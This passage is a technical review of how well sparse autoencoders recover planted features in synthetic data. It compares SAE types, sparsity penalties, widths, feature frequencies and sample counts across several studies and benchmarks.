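These checks make it unlikely that more training time or a noisier gradient alone would have produced full recovery. Neither check changed the penalty, the type of SAE or the weight initialization, so any of these could still be part of the explanation.

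### Plenty of data and just enough dimensions

The failure cannot be due to a shortage of samples. With 256 features, 64 dimensions and eight active features, the counting threshold is 1.14 samples per feature, or about 293 samples in total. Message passing should start to learn at four samples per feature, or 1,024 in total. The experiment had 262,144 samples, about 900 times the first number and 256 times the second.

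The margin in dimensions is smaller. Without nesting, the L1 rule requires about 55 dimensions, and the experiment had 64. The rule allows at most nine active features in 64 dimensions, but the number varies between samples, and more than a quarter of them have ten or more.

But the L1 rule is conservative. For large problems at this overcompleteness, Donoho and Tanner's curves allow about 17 active features if coefficients can have either sign and about 23 if they are nonnegative. Fewer than 1% of the samples have 17 or more. Nesting lowers the L1 rule's requirement to 45 dimensions at a nesting fraction of 0.5 and 34 at a fraction of 1, because child features fire so rarely, but the SAEs did no better in those settings.

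Another experiment suggests that fourfold overcompleteness is not the obstacle either. Choi and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty at the same ratio, with about 2% of the features active, and it learned nearly correct directions. In Plascencia's data, between 1.6% and 3.1% of the features are active, depending on the nesting. The two experiments also differ in size and training, so comparing them doesn't identify the cause of the incomplete recovery.

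### The limits of the grid

The penalties were all weak. For a single active feature, the largest penalty lowers the best activation by only 0.01, while the coefficients are between 1 and 2. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA with the true dictionary, penalties between 0.1 and 0.5 worked best, even though their coefficients averaged only 0.5. Every penalty in the grid is therefore at least ten times smaller than those, and the gap is wider relative to the size of the coefficients.

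Recovery got worse as the penalty rose from 0.003 to 0.01, which is some evidence against raising it further. Plascencia says the decline is consistent with L1 shrinkage but his measurements don't isolate the cause. A shrinkage of 1% or less seems too small to explain it. Recovery might improve again at much higher penalties, where sparse codes have a real advantage, but nobody has tried them with this generator.

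Plascencia also trained only plain L1 SAEs, and the type of SAE can matter a great deal. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, planted 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with ten active on average, and trained several types with 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if its best match scored above 0.95:

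| SAE type | Features recovered | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0% | 0.205 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.981 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 0.982 |

This problem is far easier than Plascencia's. The L1 rule requires only 92 of the 768 dimensions, and the 100,000 samples are about 100 times the counting threshold. A ReLU SAE that fails here probably has a poor penalty setting or another training problem, so ReLU SAEs' failure in the harder experiment is less surprising. TopK succeeds on the same data, which suggests that Plascencia's result may not extend to SAEs that fix the number of active latents.

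The ReLU scores in this benchmark may be unreliable. They compare encoder directions with the true features using inner products, but the definition doesn't say that the encoder vectors have length 1. In a related test, a ReLU SAE that received some true directions during training reportedly recovered 100% of the features with an average best score of 0.436. These numbers can't both be right if recovery means a score above 0.95. The gap between TopK and ReLU is large, but its exact size is uncertain.

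All the runs shared one planted dictionary, which was drawn at random. The draw matters for full recovery, because one pair of features with similar directions is enough to prevent it. By a rough estimate, the closest pair among 256 random directions in 64 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.5. But a few such pairs can't explain why the typical feature had no latent close to it, and another random draw would probably give a similar median.

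Twenty starts on the same data are also too few to rule out occasional full recovery. If recovery had a fixed probability in a given setting, 20 failures would rule out only probabilities above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Pooling the 200 full-batch runs lowers this bound to 1.5%, but assumes the same probability in every setting. The low cosines are better evidence than the lack of full recoveries, because they show that hardly any run came close.

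### Nesting also makes features rarer

Plascencia concludes that nesting has almost no effect. This holds for the matched share across the minibatch grid, where the best setting reached 0.046 without nesting and 0.045 with every pair nested. But in the full-batch runs with a penalty of 0.01, the median best cosine fell from 0.580 to 0.473 as the nesting fraction rose from 0 to 1, losing nearly half of its improvement over random directions.

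The decline could come from the rarity of nested features rather than from nesting itself. An independent feature appears in about 8,200 training samples, while a nested child appears in about 256. At a nesting fraction of 1, half of the features are rare children, so if the SAE learns rare features badly, the median falls near the boundary between well-learned and badly learned features. At a fraction of 0.5, only a quarter of the features are children, so the median would change less. This fits the results, which were flat up to 0.5 and declined at 0.8 and 1.

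Plascencia acknowledges this confound and proposes a control in which the children are equally rare but independent of their parents. If the median fell by the same amount in that control, the dependence between parent and child would contribute little to the decline.

Nesting cannot be the main reason for the failure in any case, because the SAEs also failed when all features were independent.

### Does the objective favour the wrong dictionary?

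Two problems could produce a bad dictionary. Wrong directions might have a lower loss than the true ones, so that even a perfect optimiser would return the wrong ones. Or the true directions might have the lowest loss, but training fails to reach them.

Several theoretical results attribute incomplete recovery to the training objective. *C²R* (2026) extends the argument about nested features to a family of mixtures. It proves that, when reconstruction is equally good, both an L1 penalty and a TopK limit favour solutions in which one latent takes over part of another's role. Such solutions reduce the sum of the activations, which lowers the L1 penalty, and under TopK they free one of the allowed latents to reconstruct something else.

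*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), concludes more generally that sparse reconstruction can favour directions that help rebuild the data but don't correspond to true features. It analyses the population objective, meaning the objective with unlimited data, and finds that merging and splitting can be favourable even there. Other failures arise in sequence, because latents that have already explained part of the data change what is left for the others to explain. Different random starts can therefore lead to different dictionaries.

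The paper identifies conditions under which recovering a feature's direction and recovering its activation pattern coincide. One is that single features dominate the events that the latents respond to. Plascencia's data look very different, since without nesting only about one sample in 400 has exactly one active feature.

The arguments about merging don't explain Plascencia's results by themselves, since his SAEs contained no clean merges and also failed without nesting. The two-feature proof also assumes that an optimiser finds the best code for each sample, while an SAE has to compute the code with its encoder. The SAE's minimum may therefore differ from the one in the proof, so Plascencia warns against concluding that training missed the minimum of its own objective.

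### How little the loss rewards sparse codes

A simple example shows how the encoder could change which solution is best. Any 64 perpendicular axes can each be given two latents that point in opposite directions. A ReLU encoder can then compute each sample's coordinates exactly, with positive coordinates on one set of latents and negative ones on the other. These 128 latents, 64 of them active at a time, reconstruct every sample without error, even if the axes have nothing to do with the planted features.

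At a nesting fraction of 0.5, the activations in the dense solution add up to roughly 23 per sample, compared with about 9 for the true code. At the best penalty, 0.003, the true code's sparsity term is therefore lower by only 0.003 × 14, or about 0.04. An SAE that reconstructed nothing would have an average loss of about 7. The dense solution therefore has the lower loss if the encoder's errors on the true code leave more than about 0.6% of the data's squared length unexplained. Even at the largest penalty, this threshold is only about 2%.

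One-pass encoders are unlikely to be that accurate with sparse codes. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the directions were nearly correct, but using the SAE's encoder instead of FISTA still lowered explained variance by 23 percentage points, far more than the margin here.

This makes the objective a plausible cause of the incomplete recovery, at least in combination with a one-pass encoder and a weak penalty. The calculation does not prove that wrong directions give the lowest loss, because an SAE could also combine the true directions with a dense code. But it explains why minimizing the loss would do little to push an SAE toward the sparse code.

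Other work also identifies the encoder as a possible cause. The ICML paper describes an additional gap for encoders with a single ReLU layer, which cannot always represent the best rule for when a latent should fire. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that only the solutions of classical sparse coding have practical guarantees of uniqueness, and suggests that an SAE's nearly linear encoder may be too weak to learn them. It cites earlier work in which learning to predict sparse codes required a specialised recurrent network, even when the dictionary was known and the correct codes were available as training targets.

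### Could training have become stuck?

Tang and colleagues offer a theory of how training could go wrong. They simplify the loss by considering only samples with one active feature. The reconstruction error on these samples is zero whenever the SAE reproduces each feature's direction correctly, even if it combines several latents to do so. Many dictionaries can meet this condition without containing any true feature.

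They also prove that the loss has many spurious partial minima. At such a point, the decoder is the best one for the current encoder, and the encoder is the best one for the current decoder among encoders that activate the same latents for the same features. Their smallest example has two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent fires for both features and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while the other never fires. Neither changing the decoder alone nor changing the encoder alone, without changing which latents fire, reduces the error, but giving each feature its own latent would remove it.

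A spurious minimum of this kind has a positive reconstruction error, equal to half of the signal in the example, but Plascencia's SAEs had almost none. The result about wrong dictionaries with zero error fits his SAEs better. But the analysed loss has no sparsity penalty, and such a penalty could distinguish between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. The simplification also requires each feature to be active in at most one sample in 256 when there are 256 features. Plascencia's independent features are active eight times as often, so the theorems do not strictly apply.

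There is some evidence that SAE training gets stuck on real networks. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B and restarted dead latents, meaning those that had stopped firing. Restarting them lowered the final loss, so ordinary training had not found the best available solution. Dead latents are probably not the main problem in Plascencia's runs, where far too many latents were active on each sample.

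In each setting, the final losses from all 20 of Plascencia's starts agreed to three decimal places. A few unlucky starts therefore probably don't explain the incomplete recovery, but different wrong dictionaries could still have nearly the same loss. Comparing the decoder directions between runs would show whether the SAEs had converged on one dictionary or on many equally good ones. Plascencia published the trained weights for this kind of analysis.

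A more direct test would start training from the planted dictionary. If the directions drifted away while the loss fell, the objective would be the problem. If they stayed in place with a lower loss than the diffuse runs, training from a random start would be failing to find a better solution. Replacing the encoder with FISTA during training, at the same penalties, would then show how much of the problem comes from the encoder. Plascencia lists such a comparison with exact sparse codes among the next steps, along with testing other dictionaries and other types of SAE.

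## Recovery as the true dictionary grows from 4 to 32 times the dimension

Choi and colleagues planted 4 to 16 times as many features as dimensions, and Korznikov and colleagues planted 32 times as many. Both gave every learner exactly as many latents as there are true features, so a wrong width can't explain a failure. A TopK SAE found almost every feature at 32 times but learned very little at 12 times, so overcompleteness alone does not determine the outcome.

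### From 3,072 to 12,288 features

Choi and colleagues used 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active features, with coefficients close to 1. They trained six types of SAE, including the matching-pursuit type and iSAE, a TopK variant that allows negative activations and discourages dictionaries in which different sparse codes give nearly the same sample. For TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and iSAE, they tried L0 values of 60, 90 and 120 and kept the best result.

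The table shows the average cosine between planted and learned directions after one-to-one matching, when all features are equally common. The last row is ConSDL, which uses FISTA throughout training.

| Learner | 3,072 features (4×) | 6,144 (8×) | 9,216 (12×) | 12,288 (16×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| BatchTopK | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
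| Matryoshka | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| iSAE | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ConSDL | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Random directions would score about 0.13 or 0.14, so at 12,288 features every SAE except the ReLU type had learned almost nothing. Two TopK runs at that size agreed with each other about as well as two random dictionaries would.

Recovery collapses at a different dictionary size for each type of autoencoder. The drop is most abrupt for matching pursuit, which falls from 0.99 to 0.17 between 6,144 and 9,216 features. The scores barely changed between random starts, so an unlucky start isn't the cause.

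Four dictionary sizes at a single dimension can't establish a transition, though the steep falls look like one. Adding features also lowered the share of features active per sample, from 2% to 0.5%, and the number of samples per feature, from 326 to 81. Any of these changes could have caused the falls. Repeating the sweep in 384 and 1,536 dimensions with the same ratios would show whether the falls get steeper as the dimension increases.

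The L1 rule doesn't predict where the SAEs fail, because it requires between 472 and 639 dimensions and 768 were available throughout. It does fit the results for ConSDL, which relies on L1 sparse coding.

### How ConSDL trains

ConSDL has a decoder but no encoder. Each update has four steps:

1. FISTA runs for 50 iterations with the current dictionary to find a nonnegative sparse code for every sample in the batch.
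2. Gradient descent adjusts the activations of the latents that FISTA chose, this time without the L1 penalty. No other latent can switch on.
3. For each active latent, the method finds the most similar direction among the other latents active on the same sample. If their cosine exceeds a set margin, it adds a penalty.
4. With the codes held fixed, one gradient step changes the decoder to reduce the reconstruction error and the similarity penalty. The method then scales each direction back to length 1.

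Readjusting the activations undoes the L1 shrinkage, which is large here. With a penalty weight of 0.4, a single feature with coefficient 1 gets an activation of 0.6.

The similarity penalty targets duplicate latents. Two copies of the same direction tend to fire together, while independent features that happen to point in similar directions rarely do. Penalising only latents that fire together therefore removes copies without pushing many real features apart.

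With 12,288 latents on activations from Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about 11 times as long per token to train as a ReLU SAE, and about 59 times as long to compute codes afterwards.

ConSDL succeeded at 12,288 features with 81 samples per feature, while DL-FISTA failed in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments at 10,000 features with only half a sample per feature. Having too few samples probably contributed to this failure but may not fully explain it, because Choi and colleagues could not get DL-FISTA to train stably in their settings.

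### Did the autoencoders have enough data?

Choi and colleagues generated a million samples for every setting and trained for five passes, which they say makes it less likely that too little data or training caused the failures. A million is well above the theoretical thresholds. With 12,288 features, the counting threshold is about 13,300 samples, and message passing should start to learn at about 197,000.

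ConSDL's success with the same million samples and the same number of passes is better evidence that the samples contained enough information.

An SAE might still need more training samples. Training lasted about 39,000 updates whatever the size of the dictionary. With 3,072 features, each feature appears in about 19,500 of the million samples, but with 12,288 it appears in only about 4,900. The larger dictionaries were harder to recover and also came with fewer examples of each feature. On real activations, Ghosh and colleagues found that directions became steadily more reproducible with more data. A simple test would be to train the largest SAEs on ten times as many fresh samples.

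### Thirty-two times as many features as dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and set each SAE's L0 to 20. The table shows the share of features each SAE type recovered. For BatchTopK with equal frequencies, a feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity was above 0.8.

| SAE type | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
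|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained 67% to 73% of the variance, so their reconstructions gave little sign of the failure.

The L1 rule requires about 203 dimensions for this problem, which has only 100. With 100 dimensions, the rule's limit is eight active features. The more precise Donoho–Tanner curves put the limit at about 14 if coefficients can have either sign and 16 if they are nonnegative. More than three-quarters of the samples have over 16 active features, so L1 coding should fail on most samples even with the true dictionary.

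The data still determine the dictionary in principle. Since 20 is well below 100, the counting threshold is only 1.25 samples per feature.

### How TopK can learn directions without correct codes

A code has to be right for one sample and is computed from only that sample's 100 numbers, whereas a direction is more like an average over thousands of samples, so many of the coding errors can cancel out.

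Suppose a TopK SAE already had the true directions and picked the 20 that overlapped most with each sample. By a rough calculation, only about seven of the 20 would be correct. But each latent's own feature would be present in about a third of the samples on which the latent fired, while a typical other feature would be present in less than 1%, so the average of those samples would still point to the right feature. The true dictionary can therefore be stable during training even if most of the selected latents are wrong.

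This doesn't explain how TopK reaches the true dictionary from a random start, or why the other types don't. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the hard limit on each sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But BatchTopK also has a hard limit, on the batch average, and it did almost as well as TopK in other experiments. Their cosines differ by at most 0.05 in Choi and colleagues' equal-frequency results, and they scored almost the same in Tang and colleagues' benchmark. This setting may instead be close to a point where recovery collapses, so that a small disadvantage is enough to reduce nearly full recovery to none.

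The training loss may also have done little to move the failing SAEs' directions. Korznikov and colleagues studied a JumpReLU SAE trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B. After 5% of training, most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, but its explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. They suggest that in such cases the encoder mainly learns to pick good combinations from a nearly random dictionary. If that also happens on synthetic data, much of the reconstruction error disappears before the directions have moved far.

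Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's success an artifact of the simple synthetic data, because partly random TopK SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on real activations. This is weak evidence, since those scores don't measure whether the directions are correct. TopK also led when they ran the same four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, which has correlated features.

### Why TopK failed on a seemingly easier problem

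TopK's average cosine was only 0.23 on Choi and colleagues' problem with 9,216 features, even though that problem looks easier than Korznikov and colleagues'. Choi and colleagues' problem is less overcomplete, it satisfies the L1 rule, and each feature is active about equally often, in roughly 0.6% of samples.

The number of active features could explain the difference. Before training, each latent points in a random direction that is slightly closer to one feature than to the rest. The latent can begin to learn that feature only if the feature is present unusually often when the latent fires. With 60 active features instead of 20, interference from the others is greater, so whether the latent fires depends less on its closest feature.

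The table gives a rough estimate of how often the closest feature is present when an untrained TopK latent fires.

| Experiment | Features | Active | Closest feature present | TopK result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 3,072 | 60 | 5.4% | cosine 0.98 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 4.4% | 99.9% recovered |
| Choi and colleagues | 6,144 | 60 | 3.2% | cosine 0.81 |
| Choi and colleagues | 9,216 | 60 | 2.3% | cosine 0.23 |
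| Choi and colleagues | 12,288 | 60 | 1.9% | cosine 0.18 |

The estimates put the TopK results in roughly the right order, but five points are too few to establish a rule. BatchTopK would start from nearly the same position on Korznikov and colleagues' data, and it failed. The amount of training may also have differed, since Korznikov and colleagues do not report how many synthetic samples or updates they used.

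### What happens when some features are rare

Choi and colleagues then made the frequencies unequal. They ranked the features and made each one's frequency proportional to 1/rank^β, so β = 0 gives equal frequencies and a larger β gives a longer tail of rare features. With 12,288 features and β = 1, six features are active on every sample and the rarest is active on about one sample in 2,000.

These are the average cosines for the smallest and largest dictionaries:

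| Learner | 3,072: β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | 12,288: β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| BatchTopK | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| iSAE | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
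| ConSDL | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Unequal feature frequencies lowered every SAE's score when there were 3,072 features. They raised TopK's score from 0.23 to 0.51 with 9,216 features (at β = 0.7), and from 0.18 to as much as 0.36 with 12,288. Korznikov and colleagues found the same pattern. TopK fell from 99.9% to 43%, while the SAE types that had found almost nothing rose to between 7% and 9%.

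Both effects make sense if common features are easier to learn. When all features are equally common, an SAE tends to recover or miss them together. When frequencies are unequal, an SAE that would otherwise succeed misses the rare features, and one that would otherwise fail recovers some of the common ones.

At β = 1, the ReLU and matching-pursuit autoencoders had negative explained variance, meaning that predicting the average sample would have been more accurate than their reconstructions. Their training had gone wrong more generally, so their low cosines are weak evidence about rare features.

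The matching-pursuit runs also show that SAEs from different runs can learn similar but wrong directions. At β = 1, their directions had an average cosine of about 0.6 with those from other runs, but only 0.2 with the planted ones. Across all methods and settings, however, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery.

Learning the rare features does little to reduce an SAE's reconstruction error. If the 43% of features that TopK recovered in Korznikov and colleagues' data were exactly the most common ones, the frequency cut-off would be about 1 in 1,100, and the missing 57% would account for only about 1.4% of all activations. For the other three SAE types, the cut-off would be about 3 in 100, and the features they found would account for roughly half of all activations. The recovered features were in fact almost all common ones, although Matryoshka found a few more of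 medium frequency and missed some of the most common.

### How unequal frequencies blur a threshold

In p samples, a feature with frequency f appears about pf times. Suppose that an SAE learns a feature once it has appeared 1,000 times. If every feature has a frequency of 1%, they all reach that number at 100,000 samples, and the recovery curve is a single step. Now suppose instead that a quarter of the features have a frequency of 10%, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%:

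| Distinct samples | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 75% |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The average curve is now the sum of four smaller steps. When frequencies vary continuously, the steps merge into a ramp. With Korznikov and colleagues' frequencies, the most common feature would reach 1,000 appearances after about 16,000 samples and the rarest after more than 300 million. Each tenfold increase in data would bring about another 23% of the features to 1,000 appearances.

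A larger dictionary with the same spread of frequencies would give the same ramp, so checking for steeper curves at larger m would reveal no transition, even though every feature has a sharp threshold. Plotting recovery against pf instead of p would align these thresholds.

Such a plot requires separate scores for common and rare features. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes a suitable design, with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions. It groups the features by how often they fire (2% or 20% of samples) and how strongly, and measures the share recovered in each group. Strength also matters because missing a weak feature adds less to the reconstruction error than missing a strong one.

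The number of appearances a feature needs to be learned is probably not fixed. In Choi and colleagues' equal-frequency data with 12,288 features, each feature appeared about 4,900 times, and TopK learned almost none of them. At β = 1, only about a tenth of the features appeared that often, but TopK's average cosine was 0.36, as expected if it had recovered about a quarter of the features and the rest were no better than random.

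Common features may make rarer ones easier to learn. At β = 1, the most common tenth of the features account for nearly three-quarters of all activations. Once an SAE has learned these features, it can reconstruct most of each sample, which leaves less interference when it learns the rarer ones. If this effect occurs, each feature's threshold depends on which features the SAE has already learned, and plotting against pf would only partly line up the steps.

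### How many samples it takes to see every feature

An SAE can't learn a feature that never appears in its data. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a lower bound on the data needed when each sample activates only one of N decoder directions. For every direction to be used at least once, with a probability q of missing any, the number of samples must be at least

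(N − 1) ln(N(1 − q)/q).

This grows like N log N. With 3,200 directions and q = 5%, it comes to about 35,000 samples.

In the planted-dictionary experiments, each sample contains k features, so far fewer samples are enough. If all features are equally common, the number needed is approximately

p = (m/k) ln(m/q).

That is about 1,800 samples for Korznikov and colleagues' dictionary and 2,500 for Choi and colleagues' largest, below the respective counting thresholds of 4,000 and 13,300. If all features are equally frequent, seeing every feature is therefore not the limiting requirement in either experiment. It would be only if fewer than about 11 or 12 features were active per sample.

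With the unequal frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, a 95% chance of seeing every feature at least once requires about two million samples, more than 1,000 times as many as with equal frequencies. Even then, the rarest features would appear only a few times.

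## Learners wider or narrower than the true dictionary

Choi et al. and Korznikov et al. could match the SAE's width to the planted dictionary, but on a real network the experimenter has to guess the right width. An SAE with too few latents misses some features and distorts the ones it learns. An SAE with too many can still find every feature, but it may also contain duplicates, combinations of features and dead latents.

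### The first width sweep

This line of work began in 2022 with Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Its researchers thought an SAE might well reconstruct the data without finding the true features, and were slightly surprised when it found them. Feature frequencies in their synthetic data fell exponentially from the first feature to the last. They trained ReLU SAEs, varying the L1 penalty and the width together, and scored the learned directions by MMCS.

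With the correct width, recovery was good for penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3. Too few latents fired when the penalty was above that range. The SAEs reconstructed the data well but learned poor directions when it was below, the same failure Plascencia later found throughout his grid. His largest penalty was 0.01, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained their SAEs with 0.0001. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the experiments may scale their data and losses differently. Still, Conjecture's sweep is another reason to suspect that weak penalties contributed to the later failures.

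With the penalty fixed at 0.1, SAEs between one and eight times the correct width recovered the features almost completely, though MMCS fell slowly as the width grew. Part of this decline came from the fixed penalty, because wider SAEs needed larger penalties in the joint sweep. SAEs below the correct width can't reach a high MMCS because each latent can match at most one feature exactly.

In these results, a generous width and a tuned penalty seemed to be enough, but the planted dictionary had only two features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such a small ratio makes recovery easier. In their own experiment, with 32 features per dimension, three of the four SAE types failed even at the correct width.

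### What the surplus latents do

MMCS also doesn't measure the main drawback of extra width, which is surplus latents. An SAE with eight latents per feature can score a perfect 1 even though seven-eighths of its latents aren't needed. With planted data, the experimenter can discard the surplus, but a researcher reading through the latents of an SAE trained on a language model has no list of true features to identify it.

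Some of the surplus latents may be duplicates. An L1 penalty does little to prevent them, because it is the same for two identical latents with activations of 0.5 as for one with an activation of 1. A TopK limit does discourage them, because the second copy takes up a place among the active latents that a different latent could fill.

Other latents may represent combinations of features. As in the example of "animal" and "dog", a latent that points between two features that often fire together can lower the L1 penalty. A narrow SAE would have to give up a true direction to include such a latent, while a wide one can keep both true directions and add the combination as a third latent.

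When an SAE has more latents than there are true features, the extra latents may die. Conjecture found almost no dead latents in SAEs with no more latents than features, and more as the width or the sparsity penalty increased.

How much surplus latents harm recovery depends on the experiment. Tang and colleagues' TopK SAEs had 16 latents per feature and still recovered 85% of the features. In Plascencia's full-batch runs, doubling the width raised the matched share more than any other change, but it also produced the only splits.

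### Guessing the right width

Conjecture proposed three ways to choose the width and penalty without knowing the true features.

One way to choose a learner's width and sparsity penalty is to look for dead latents. In the toy data, the largest combination of width and penalty that left no latents dead was also among the best for recovery.

Another way to choose the sparsity penalty and the width is to watch how the loss changes as the penalty rises. The reconstruction error stays nearly flat and then jumps. The sum of the activations also has a flat stretch before it collapses to zero. Recovery was good where the two flat stretches overlapped. If the SAE is too narrow, there is no such region, because any increase in sparsity damages the reconstruction. This method was better at identifying the penalty than the width.

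The last method is to compare SAEs of different widths. For each direction in the smaller dictionary, the researcher finds the closest direction in the larger one, then averages the cosines. The reasoning is that two SAEs that are both wide enough should agree, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. An SAE that is too narrow should have learned mixtures of features or only the most common ones. Duplicates and dead latents in the larger dictionary don't affect the average.

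Agreement is useful evidence but not proof, since some of Choi and colleagues' matching-pursuit SAEs agreed fairly well with each other on wrong directions.

When Conjecture applied its methods to a small language model, the results looked so different from those on the toy data that the researchers could not tell whether they had found the true features. They planned to change the toy data until it behaved more like the language model.

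### Why a narrow learner mixes features

Minimizing reconstruction error pushes a narrow SAE towards a worse solution than learning the most common features correctly and ignoring the others.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for two perpendicular features, both with coefficient 1. Feature 1 is active in 100 samples, and feature 2 is also active in 30 of those. If the latent points exactly along feature 1, the SAE reconstructs feature 1 perfectly and misses feature 2 every time, for a total squared error of 30. If the latent tilts 20 degrees towards feature 2, the SAE makes a small error on the 70 samples with feature 1 alone but reconstructs the other 30 better, and the total falls to about 19. This is the lowest error possible with one latent, so more data or longer training would not correct the tilt. With a second latent, the SAE could use the two true directions and have no error.

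The latent tilts because the features are correlated. If feature 2 fired equally often with and without feature 1, the SAE could add feature 2's average contribution to every reconstruction through the offset b, and tilting the latent would improve reconstruction much less.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this mixing "hedging" and built their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, to expose SAEs to it. They think new SAE designs should learn to separate features even when the SAE is too narrow to represent them all. A score below 1 on the benchmark does not necessarily mean that training failed, because the best solution at this width for ordinary reconstruction losses may contain mixed directions.

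### Scores at a quarter of the true width

The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Base frequencies range from 40% for the most common features to 0.05% for the rarest. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and at most one of them can be active at a time. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. A typical feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

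The L1 rule requires about 420 dimensions for this problem, and the counting threshold is 1.05 samples per feature. The benchmark is well above both, so neither limit explains the scores.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They scored the learned directions by MCC. They also treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature and scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector.

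Matryoshka SAEs had the best directions and detectors, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but their reconstructions were poor. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but scored poorly on both measures of recovery. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs fell between these two, with similar results. Ranking the SAEs by explained variance would therefore have put one of the worst types for recovery first. The same pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the trees.

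Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear classifiers on the true labels for the 4,096 most common features, and these classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974. The samples therefore contained enough information for a linear classifier to detect these features accurately, but the SAEs, which had no labels, did not fully extract it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained another 35 SAEs on the benchmark, covering the same five types and seven values of L0. Their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. As L0 increased, MCC rose gently or levelled off, while F1 fell steadily for most types but peaked at an L0 of 25 to 30 for Matryoshka. A larger L0 adds false alarms, which lower F1 even if the directions stay the same.

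Chanin also checked whether sparse probing, a common test for SAEs on language models, can detect these differences. The test trains a classifier on a small number of latents. With 16 latents, the classifiers detected single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly all the SAEs, including those with MCC near the bottom of the range.

### How matching pursuit reconstructs without recovering

Every latent that a matching-pursuit SAE picks reduces the remaining error, even if the latent is unrelated to the features in the sample.

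The gain from such an irrelevant pick shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. By a standard estimate for random vectors, the best of 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.24 with a given target, so subtracting the target's component along that direction removes about 6% of the target's squared length. In 1,536 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.10 and the gain is only 1%.

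This fits what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw when they varied the dimension over that range. As they reduced it, explained variance fell for every autoencoder type except matching pursuit, as expected when features interfere more. Matching pursuit's explained variance rose, while its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that a more powerful encoder can overfit the accidental overlaps between features, and suggest that this may be why simple encoders are so hard to beat in practice.

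That conclusion may depend on the SAE's width. A narrow SAE has no latents for three-quarters of the features, so it always leaves a remainder for irrelevant latents to fit. Results at full width suggest that matching pursuit does much better when this remainder is smaller.

### Learning rare features faster

A wider SAE has room for rarer features, but it still has to learn them. Vafaii and colleagues designed BeFOND, their encoder-free method, partly to learn rare features.

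In ordinary gradient descent, a latent's direction improves only on samples where the latent is active. If a feature has frequency f and its codes are already correct, the error in its direction shrinks in proportion to

e^(−ηft),

where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. At the benchmark's base frequencies, from 40% to 0.05%, the rarest features would take 800 times as long as the commonest. Most SAEs use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the updates and reduces this imbalance. In a simplified case, Vafaii and colleagues prove that the ratio between the slowest and fastest directions is still at least the square root of the frequency ratio, which is 28 here.

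BeFOND uses natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the model's predictions, whereas ordinary gradients use how far the parameters move. Moving the direction of a rare latent changes few predictions, so the method allows a larger step. In the ideal case this cancels f, and every error shrinks as e^(−ηt). The proof assumes that the codes stay fixed during the update and that the model's expected activation statistics match its inferred ones. In practice these statistics match only approximately.

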